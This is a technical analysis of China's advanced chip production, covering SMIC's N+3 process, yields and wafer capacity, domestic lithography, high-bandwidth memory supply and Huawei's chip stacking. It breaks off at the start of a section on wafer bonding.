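Huawei's AI chips have followed its phone chips onto SMIC's processes. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, from 2019, on a process that used EUV. SMIC later made dies for the 910B and 910C on its earlier 7 nm generations, most probably N+2, although accounts of the 910B differ. Epoch AI places the Ascend 950 and next year's 960 on N+3, and expects the 970, due in late 2028, to use a denser successor called N+4.

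### Two teardowns of the Kirin 9030

Two firms have cut up the Kirin 9030 and measured it, starting with the Canadian firm TechInsights in December 2025. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies the process as N+3 from the chip's structure and dimensions, and concludes that it is denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights sells the measurements to subscribers. According to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, the firm has since reconstructed the full sequence of masks.

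SemiAnalysis published many of its numbers in June 2026. Ahmad and Wagner's team cut the chip in two perpendicular directions, through both logic and memory, and photographed the slices with an electron microscope. For comparison, they did the same with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on its N6 process. They calculated density from the areas of two cells, the standard circuits used as building blocks. A simple logic gate was weighted 60% and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, 40%. The gate pitch largely sets a cell's width.

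| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | | 113.4 | 107.7 |

Some of the N+2 values are calculated from the percentage changes Ahmad and Wagner give. They caution that the smallest measurements come from only a few cuts, so the relative differences are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

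SMIC's N+3 is about 5% denser than TSMC's N6, entirely because its cell is 12 nm shorter. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that N6 uses EUV for several layers. SMIC has therefore matched the density of an EUV process without using EUV. But TSMC introduced N6 in 2020, and Nvidia's A100, from the same year, used a closely related TSMC process.

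TechInsights and SemiAnalysis differ somewhat on how much the transistors improved. Wccftech's *Huawei's Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* reports that TechInsights saw little change in the spacing of fins and gates, while SemiAnalysis reports that the gate pitch shrank by 9.5%. By either account, the finest wiring shrank most, by 19%, and this is also where multi-patterning is hardest.

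### Why the tighter pitch did not make a better chip

The comparison with Intel drew attention. The M0 wires on Intel's Panther Lake processors, made on its 18A process, are 36 nm apart, farther than on the Kirin. But 18A's densest cells hold about 184 million transistors per square millimetre, a figure implied by Ahmad and Wagner's estimate that N+3 is 38% less dense.

M0 wires only connect transistors inside a cell. SMIC fits five of them between the power lines at the top and bottom of the cell, compared with four in N+2 and N6, and it needs the tight pitch to do this in a shorter cell. Intel moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which freed room on the front for signals. It can therefore space its finest wires farther apart and still fit more transistors into the same area. Intel could print M0 at 32 nm on 18A if it wanted to.

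SMIC also used weaker transistors to reach its density. Each transistor in the Kirin's cells has two fins, and more fins would let it switch a larger current. TSMC offers N6 customers a second set of cells, with three fins per transistor, for the parts of a chip that limit its speed. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin.

In benchmarks, the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier, and its efficiency is further behind. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5.

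Comparing Huawei's chip with Apple's M1, a 2020 chip made on TSMC's 5 nm process, helps show how much of the gap is due to SMIC's process, because the fast cores of the two chips draw about the same power. The M1 core is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, while its clock is only about 16% faster, so most of the gap comes from the core's design. But a denser process gives designers more transistors to work with, so the effects of process and design are hard to separate. An AI chip consists largely of many copies of simple arithmetic units, so it depends less on a sophisticated core than a phone chip does, but the higher energy use is still a disadvantage.

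SMIC can probably go further with DUV. Ahmad and Wagner sketch an N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. To reach that density, SMIC would have to reduce the pitch of the M2 metal layer from 40 nm to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then need a k1 of 0.245, just under the physical limit, so M2 would need quadruple patterning as well. Their hypothetical N+5 reaches 164 million by moving power delivery to the back of the wafer, as Intel did, but it would cost much more. Beyond that, Huawei's plans rely on stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors.

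### Yield

The simplest model of yield assumes that a single random defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

With the area in square centimetres and the density in defects per square centimetre, it gives:

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.26 | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 20% | 7% |

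The first row is roughly what TSMC achieved with its mature 7 nm process. The second corresponds to Epoch AI's example of a phone chip with a 70% yield.

Smaller dies increase output by more than the difference in yield percentages, because more of them also fit on a wafer. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm² or 80 of 665 mm². At 0.26 defects per cm², around 50 of the smaller dies work, compared with 14 of the larger ones. Both chips use two dies, so one wafer provides enough for about 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs.

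SMIC publishes no yields, and outside estimates for AI chips are low. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate of 20% from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank. Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on an excerpt posted on social media. Tom's Hardware gives a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, in an article on the company's plans for 2026.

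The 910C's yields are low partly because its die is large. On a die that size, a yield of 20% implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, and 30% implies 0.18. That is about twice TSMC's level, on a process whose problems TSMC solved years ago. If SMIC reached the same defect densities on N+3, between 38% and 48% of the Ascend 950's dies would work. SMIC may well not have reached them yet, because N+3 has more steps than N+2. 3DTested quotes a TechInsights analyst, Rajesh Krishnamurthy, as expecting "significant yield challenges" because of the tight wiring.

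The estimates also don't all count the same thing. Cambricon's 20% excludes dies that work but miss their speed or voltage targets, some of which it could sell as lower-grade products. Designers of AI chips can also switch off a faulty core and sell the chip with the remaining cores. The formula ignores this, so it somewhat understates how many large dies are usable.

### How many advanced wafers China makes

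Estimates of capacity vary by more than a factor of two. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's output of 7 nm and 5 nm-class wafers at fewer than 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 45,000 a month at SMIC alone by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. CSIS's sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

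Tom's Hardware cites a capacity of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more for 2026, but that figure covers everything at 22 nm and below. It is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's forecast, which would leave little or no capacity for 14 nm and 22 nm chips. Capacity for 7 nm is therefore probably well below 60,000 wafers a month.

Even the lowest estimate looks sufficient for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's production estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,600 wafers a month at 50 good dies per wafer. The 430,000 910Cs in the same estimate would take another 4,500 at a 20% yield, if SMIC made all their dies this year. The total is about 8,000 wafers a month, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues likewise expected memory to limit Huawei's output in 2026 more than SMIC's factories would. But Huawei's phones also need wafers, and *China's AI chip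 race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a queue of other designers already facing a shortage.

More factories are on the way. Nikkei's sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some spoke of a further 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants, whose ownership is unclear, and their capacity could eventually exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has reportedly begun 7 nm production and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Production takes around eight months, so a line that starts up in December 2026 won't add to the supply of finished Ascend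 chips until the summer of 2027.

SMIC's accounts don't show how much advanced capacity it has, because the company doesn't report its 7 nm business separately. Its total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million wafers a month in 8-inch equivalents, according to TrendForce, or about 470,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers that advanced chips use. By the estimates above, advanced chips would account for between 4% and 10% of that capacity.

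SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, and its net profit rose to $479 million, 3.6 times that of a year earlier. Average prices rose about 5.7% from the previous quarter, and AnySilicon reports that SMIC then negotiated further increases for the third quarter where capacity was tightest. Third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028.

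Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, attributes the Chinese foundries' profits in the first half of 2026 to older processes and mainly Chinese customers, so those profits are weak evidence about N+3. High profits still help SMIC pay for new plants. It spent $8.1 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and planned to spend about the same in 2026.

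### The dies that TSMC made

TSMC in Taiwan made many of the dies in Huawei's early AI chips, so Huawei's early output is not a reliable measure of SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of the export controls. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million and says Huawei bought them through Sophgo, a chip designer that has denied doing business with Huawei.

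By Patel and colleagues' count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each. In 2025 it was set to ship 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two. Together these chips contain about 2 million dies. The TSMC stock could therefore have supplied every Ascend from both years, even after allowing for dies lost in packaging. Huawei also used SMIC's dies, but no one can infer from the shipments how many SMIC could make.

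Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about mid-2026. If they were right, the Ascend 950 is the first of Huawei's AI chips to depend on SMIC for large volumes. They also believe Huawei was still getting server processors and network switch chips from TSMC through shell companies in 2025, which would have left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

### Chinese lithography machines

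SMIC makes N+3 mostly on imported equipment. Multi-patterning shifts much of the work to etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers are stronger. Huawei also has its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, which Patel and colleagues say raised $2.8 billion.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is the established Chinese manufacturer of lithography machines. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 SMEE presented two machines that it says are in volume production, with more than 90% of their key components from China. SMEE also says that its machines have processed over 10 million wafers. Sputnik's *中国新一代光刻机模型亮相第九届中国进博会* (2026), which relays the company's statement, describes the two as dry machines, with air under the lens, that use older light sources of 248 nm and 365 nm. Air keeps the numerical aperture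 below 1, so even the 248 nm model can't print a half-pitch under 62 nm. It could comfortably print only the top two of the Kirin 9030's 14 wiring layers.

Immersion machines matter much more for AI chips, and China made real progress on them in 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), citing The Information, reports that a state-backed company in Shanghai has begun producing them and is due to make its first deliveries this year to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) names the company as Shanghai Aishengna and says it has delivered five machines, which chipmakers are now testing.

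A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected Chinese immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast looks pessimistic, but it could still prove right, since five machines under test are not commercial scale. The new machines can print 28 nm-class chips in one exposure. For 7 nm, they would need alignment good enough for multi-patterning, and heise online reports that Chinese machines are well behind ASML's in alignment. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 as the date for a viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need.

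An EUV machine would let SMIC drop most of its multi-patterning. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* (2025). Its builders used parts from older ASML machines. The Chinese government wants working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025).

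Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed an EUV light source in October 2026. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's production machines have sources of 250 watts or more, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long at 15 watts. An analyst cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* compares China's position with ASML's in 2004. ASML then needed about 15 years to reach volume production, but it had no finished machine to copy.

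## The ban on high-bandwidth memory and China's substitutes

SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, but each chip also needs memory. Since December 2024 Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have needed American licences to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Huawei has so far used foreign stacks from before the ban and its own memory, whose manufacturer it doesn't name. Morgan Stanley analysts say CXMT began making HBM in volume only in November 2026. Some Korean memory still reaches China illegally.

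### Building a stack

Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. A server's memory module typically sends data to the processor over 64 lines. A stack of HBM3E, the generation on Nvidia's B300, uses 1,024. At 9.2 gigabits per second on each line, it delivers:

1,024 × 9.2 ÷ 8 = 1,178 gigabytes per second

A circuit board has no room for thousands of such lines, so the memory has to sit within a few millimetres of the processor. Space there is tight, and manufacturers therefore stack the dies, roughly as follows:

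1. A memory factory makes DRAM dies on a wafer. It also etches thousands of narrow holes into each die, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper. These vertical connections are called through-silicon vias.
2. The factory fixes the wafer to a temporary support and grinds down its back, from about 775 micrometres to around 50, half the thickness of a sheet of paper. This exposes the lower ends of the copper.
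3. It tests the dies, cuts the wafer and throws away the dies that failed.
4. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve dies on a base die, with tiny solder bumps joining each layer to the next. Samsung and Micron press the dies together with heat, through a film that fills the gaps. SK hynix melts the solder of the whole stack at once and then fills the gaps with resin.
5. A packaging company places the finished stack beside the processor on an interposer, whose fine wiring has room for all the lines.

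The base die doesn't store the model's data. It passes data between the stack and the processor, and contains circuits for testing and repair.

Thinning and bonding the dies is difficult for a newcomer because thin dies warp and crack, and thousands of bumps have to connect in every layer. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but that falls to 66% if each bond succeeds 95% of the time.

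CXMT may have even more trouble with the DRAM dies. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives yields of 30% for making the dies and 70% for the later steps, and describes a stack of eight layers with 3,000 vertical connections each. The combined yield is 21%, which agrees with the 20% to 30% in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), but the breakdown comes only from this small Hungarian hardware site. If it is right, each bond succeeds about 96% of the time, and CXMT has to make 38 dies for every working stack of eight. SK hynix, with an overall yield of around 70%, needs about 11.

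### How memory limits the speed of an answer

In decode, a chip has to read the weights it uses from memory for every token. For a single conversation, this sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, that means reading 37 gigabytes. The key-value cache adds about 9 gigabytes when the conversation is 128,000 tokens long. With Huawei's and Nvidia's specifications, the limits are:

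| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Tokens per second, short context | 86 | 108 | 216 |
| Tokens per second, 128,000 tokens | 70 | 87 | 174 |
| Chips needed to store the weights | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The speeds are based on the bandwidth of one chip, although none of the three chips can hold the whole model. If the chips in the last row split the memory reads perfectly, six 910Cs could generate at most 519 tokens per second in a short conversation, five 950DTs 541 and three B300s 649. Real systems are slower because the chips holding a token's experts do most of the reading while the others sit idle, and because the chips must exchange results. Some operators get around the limit by using a small model to propose several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass.

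Serving many users at once also reduces the data read per token, but by less than it would with a model that uses all its weights for every token. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of 256 experts per token, and different users' tokens need different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 32 simultaneous conversations would use about 64% of them, and the chips would read about 430 gigabytes to write 32 tokens, or about 14 gigabytes per token instead of the 37 needed for a single conversation. With 256 conversations, the chips would read 2.6 gigabytes per token.

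### Stacks from before the ban

Huawei stockpiled foreign memory while China could still import it. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the company had accumulated 13 million HBM stacks, with Samsung as the main supplier. At eight stacks per chip, that was enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

Most of this stock has probably been used by now. The chips in SemiAnalysis's shipment figures for 2024 and 2025, plus the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, would use about 11 million stacks, at four per older single-die 910B. That would leave fewer than 2 million at the end of 2026, and packaging losses would reduce that further. This assumes that the 13 million includes the stacks in chips Huawei had already sold. Neither company has published figures that would confirm this or rule it out.

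The old stacks are also too slow for Huawei's newer chips. Each stack in a 910C holds 16 gigabytes and delivers 400 gigabytes per second, so a 950DT would need ten of them to reach its specified bandwidth.

### HiBL and HiZQ

Huawei announced two types of memory of its own in September 2025. HiBL 1.0 goes into the Ascend 950PR, the version for prefill, and HiZQ 2.0 into the 950DT, the version for decode and training.

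| | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per chip | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 80 ms | 36 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, most tokens per second | 43 | 108 |

To lower the cost, Huawei gave HiBL less than half the speed of HiZQ, but almost the same capacity. The 950DT, which uses HiZQ, has half the memory speed and capacity of the B300. HiBL's low speed does little harm in prefill, which is limited mostly by arithmetic. Huawei says HiBL is much cheaper than HBM3E or HBM4E, but it has published no prices for HiBL or HiZQ, so outsiders can't check how much HiBL saves.

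They also don't know who makes the DRAM dies. Huawei is primarily a chip designer and has no large memory factory under its own name, so a supplier presumably makes the dies. This matters for estimates of Chinese production, because a company making HiZQ in quantity would already be a volume manufacturer of HBM. Downing found no such company in November 2026.

Huawei's plans depend on much faster memory. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), the Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes per second. The 960PR, due in the third quarter, will have 192 gigabytes at 2.4 terabytes per second, the same ratio of speed to capacity as HiBL 1.0. The 970 is to reach 14.4 terabytes per second in 2028, and the 980 is to reach 38.4 in 2029. From the 950DT to the 980, capacity would grow by a factor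 of 2.7 and bandwidth by a factor of 9.6.

A paper that Huawei will present in February 2027 may indicate how it hopes to design its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The agenda of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading chip-design conference, describes a custom HBM that includes memory controllers and has five layers joined by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding. The design has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as HBM3E, so it could match HBM3E's bandwidth with each line running at 2.3 gigabits per second, a quarter of HBM3E's speed. Slower lines are easier to make, which would help a company without access to the best factories.

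In wafer-on-wafer bonding, the factory joins whole wafers, copper to copper, and cuts them afterwards, so it can't discard bad dies before stacking. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of five-layer stacks would contain only good dies. At 70%, the share would be 17%. Spare circuits can repair some faults, but the method is still more promising for DRAM that a factory already makes well than for DRAM with a 30% yield.

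ISSCC accepts only papers with measurements from real chips (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*), so Huawei must have working samples, though that doesn't mean it can mass-produce them. The agenda doesn't give the stack's measured speed, its yield or the purpose of each of the five layers, and it doesn't connect the design with HiZQ. 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) assumes the memory is mainly for Ascend chips, which is plausible.

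### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT had 10% of the world DRAM market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Reuters. In September the company announced volume production on G5, its newest DRAM process. Zhang and Tao (2026), in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*, report that G5 uses self-aligned quadruple patterning, the method SMIC needs for its finest wires, to reach a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in the memory array.

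虎嗅's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) puts CXMT's G5 DRAM process roughly level with SK hynix's 1c generation, which uses EUV on five or six layers. But CXMT's costs per bit are still higher than those of its foreign rivals, and the increase of at least 50% in dies per wafer that it claims includes defective dies. The first G5 products are for phones, so the announcement offers little information about HBM.

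CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, according to Reuters' sources. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making the memory in small quantities. In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. One of the two expected limited production to start within two months. In tests, the stacks performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 than its HBM3E, and they were likely to cost more than foreign ones. CXMT did not respond to Reuters.

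The early-December reports of mass production come from a Morgan Stanley research note dated 5 December. *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) quotes the bank's analysts as saying their checks showed CXMT had started volume production of HBM3E in November, with a yield of about 40%. CXMT was aiming for a yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

This is compatible with Downing's 25 November finding that no Chinese company had HBM in volume, because a wafer started in November would take months to become a finished stack and Reuters had described the planned production as limited. Neither 林 nor 快科技 gives a figure for how much CXMT has made so far.

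The yield is also disputed. The Japanese bank Nomura put it at about 25% after final testing, in a report two days before Morgan Stanley's. The two banks may be measuring at different stages, since a stack can pass its first tests and fail later ones. Even Nomura's figure would be a good start for CXMT, according to 快科技, because Samsung and SK hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10% to 20%. But the Korean companies have since moved to newer generations. Samsung told investors in July 2026 that it had expanded sales of HBM4, the next generation, and sent customers samples of HBM4E. At ISSCC it will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 gigabits per second on each line. With that generation's 2,048 lines, a stack would deliver about 4.4 terabytes per second, more than all the memory on an Ascend 950DT. CXMT's papers at the conference cover DDR5 and LPDDR6, memory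 for servers and phones, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026).

### How many AI chips the memory can equip

Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E in 2027 for about 800,000 AI accelerators. More than 80% of the AI chips that China ships that year would still lack domestic HBM3E, which implies total shipments of over 4 million. The remaining chips would need foreign HBM, cheaper memory such as HiBL, or designs that place ordinary DRAM directly on older logic chips.

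CXMT has enough wafers to make much more HBM than the 800,000 accelerators need. If each accelerator uses eight stacks of eight dies, CXMT would have to make 128 million dies at a yield of 40%. About 580 dies of 110 square millimetres fit on a wafer, so this would take around 18,000 wafers a month for a year. Nomura expects CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so HBM would need only 5% of it, or 8% at Nomura's lower yield. Stacking and testing are more likely to limit production. CXMT's 17.1-billion-yuan plant for stacking and packaging HBM in Shanghai was due in mid-2026, but Nomura now expects it at the end of the year.

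Epoch AI estimated that CXMT and the smaller firm XMC would supply HBM for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. That looks too high if CXMT only started volume production in November, unless the two companies also make some of the memory that Huawei sells under its own name. Reuters' sources also said that Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to increase output. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs have risen.

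### Korean memory for the next Ascend

Huawei has told some customers that the Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*. Chinese manufacturers can't make enough HBM, and Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves, according to a summary of the article in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Because of the ban, customers would probably have to rely on smugglers or old stock.

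A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Samsung and SK hynix said they comply with export rules, and SK hynix added that it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. Other buyers could still have resold the two companies' memory.

The evidence for these claims is thin. Stan quotes TechRadar's objection that the article "leans heavily on anonymous dealers" and gives no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. The Information said the extent of the smuggling was unclear. Reuters' sources independently said that HBM could cost several times more through unofficial channels, which supports the price rise but not the claim about the 960DT. ServerNews mentions that unnamed online sources claim the chip will use HiZQ instead.

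The 960DT's specifications are consistent with Korean memory. A twelve-layer HBM3E stack holds 36 gigabytes and delivers about 1.2 terabytes per second, so eight of them would give the 288 gigabytes and 9.6 terabytes per second that Huawei has announced. Huawei could also have designed its own memory to match these figures. Eight of CXMT's stacks, each with eight 3-gigabyte layers and the speed of HBM3, would give only 192 gigabytes and about 6.6 terabytes per second. A 960DT with this memory would generate answers about a third more slowly.

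At the broker's price, eight Korean stacks would cost $32,000, which is more than the price of about $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete Ascend 950DT, including its memory.

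## LogicFolding and the joining and stacking of chips

A designer that can't get smaller transistors can still put more transistors into one package. The simpler way is to place two dies side by side and wire them together, as Huawei did in the Ascend 910C. Stacking layers of logic on top of each other is harder. Huawei calls its version of stacking LogicFolding and first sold it in September 2026, in the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip.

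### Two dies side by side

The 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres each are too large together to print in one piece. The Ascend 950's two dies of about 400 would just fit into one, but splitting them improves the yield. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the yield formula gives:

| Processor with 800 mm² of logic | Silicon used per working processor |
|---|---|
| One large die | 6,400 mm² |
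| Two half-size dies, joined untested | 6,400 mm² |
| Two half-size dies, tested before joining | 2,300 mm² |

Splitting a large die in two saves silicon only if the manufacturer tests the halves and discards the bad ones before joining them. Two untested halves are both good only 12% of the time, the same as one large die. The saving is larger on a process with more defects. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about TSMC's level, testing first would save only a third of the silicon. The joining step can also fail, and a failed package wastes its memory stacks as well as the dies. For Huawei, the memory stacks are scarcer.

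The link between the dies also has drawbacks, because wiring in a package is coarser than wiring on a die and each connection needs driver circuits that use area and power. Huawei specifies 270 gigabytes per second in each direction for the 910C's link, while each die reads its own half of the memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second. A die therefore reads the other half at about a sixth of that speed, and programmers do better to treat the two dies as separate processors. They can treat Nvidia's Blackwell as one processor because the link between its dies carries 5,000 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than either die gets from its own memory.

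The slow link matters less when arithmetic limits the speed. Each 910C die does about 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second. By the rule from How To Scale Your Model, the link would slow a matrix multiplication split between the dies only if the split dimension were below about 2,800. Large models use bigger matrices than that.

Huawei's next chips depend heavily on this kind of packaging. The company plans to double performance with each generation from the 950 to the 970, a fourfold gain by late 2028. Epoch AI expects the denser N+4 process to improve performance by only 20%. If clock speeds and circuit designs stayed the same, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon as the 950, or about seven dies of 400 square millimetres. With eight memory stacks, each package would have 15 parts. If each part joined correctly 99% of the time, 86% of packages would work, but at 97% only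 63% would.

### Who can join them

Besides the large packaging companies JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, China has SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and JCET founded in 2014. It specialises in denser packages, including ones with silicon interposers. TSMC is well ahead in package size. In 2026 its packages can cover 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die, and the company plans to reach 14 times by 2028.

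Stacking logic requires hybrid bonding, the copper-to-copper method that Huawei also uses in its custom HBM design. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, on why Huawei bonds whole wafers. Yang says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control machines that bond individual dies, but wafer bonders, a speciality of the Austrian company EVG, are easier to buy. Yang also says the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech now supply bonding tools precise enough for LogicFolding, with help from China's state chip fund.

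Export controls may not be the main reason for joining whole wafers instead of individual dies. The Congressional Research Service found that much of the equipment for joining dies was not controlled, and joining wafers allows finer connections.

Huawei could also draw on Chinese experience with wafer bonding. YMTC, a flash memory maker in Wuhan, has for years built memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bonded them face to face, a method it calls Xtacking. BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022. In February 2025 the Korean press reported that Samsung had agreed to license YMTC's bonding patents for its next generation of flash memory, presumably because it couldn't easily design around them. But flash memory has spare cells that can replace faulty ones, so it tolerates bonding faults better than a processor does.

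### Why shorter wires are faster

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the theory behind LogicFolding at a conference on 25 May 2026. In the accompanying paper, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), she proposes that chip designers should measure progress by how much time they save rather than by how small they make transistors. She published an expanded version in July.

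The time constant, written τ (tau), comes from basic circuit theory. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge a wire, and the time this takes depends on:

τ = resistance × capacitance

After one τ, the voltage has covered 63% of the distance to its final value. Resistance and capacitance both grow in proportion to the wire's length, so τ grows with the square of the length. For example, a fine wire 100 micrometres long might have a resistance of 5,000 ohms and a capacitance of 20 femtofarads. Its τ is then 100 picoseconds, almost a third of a clock cycle at 3.1 GHz. If the wire were 30% shorter, τ would be 49 picoseconds. Designers limit the delay by splitting long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, but these take up area and use power.

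Shorter wires also save energy. Charging and discharging a wire once takes:

energy = capacitance × voltage²

A wire that is 30% shorter needs 30% less energy at the same voltage. Signals also take less time to cross it, and the designer can use the time saved to run the transistors more slowly at a lower voltage. This reduces energy further, because the energy used per switch is proportional to the square of the voltage.

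He Tingbo extends τ from single wires to transistors, whole chips and data centres, and proposes reducing it at every level. The same paper therefore covers Huawei's UnifiedBus network and its optical links. She writes the τ of a complete system as a function of the τ at each level, but doesn't specify the function. She also gives different rates of improvement for different products, about 1.3 times a year for phones and up to 10 times for AI systems. The "τ scaling law" is therefore closer to a design goal than to a prediction. Ahmad and Wagner note that engineers elsewhere call the same approach system-technology co-optimisation.

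### One circuit on two layers

A processor stores intermediate results in circuits called flip-flops. The logic between one flip-flop and the next has to finish within one clock cycle, so the slowest path limits the clock speed of the whole chip. LogicFolding moves some of the gates in these slow paths to a second layer, so a signal travels a few micrometres up or down instead of hundreds of micrometres sideways.

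Wafer bonding of this kind generally works as follows:

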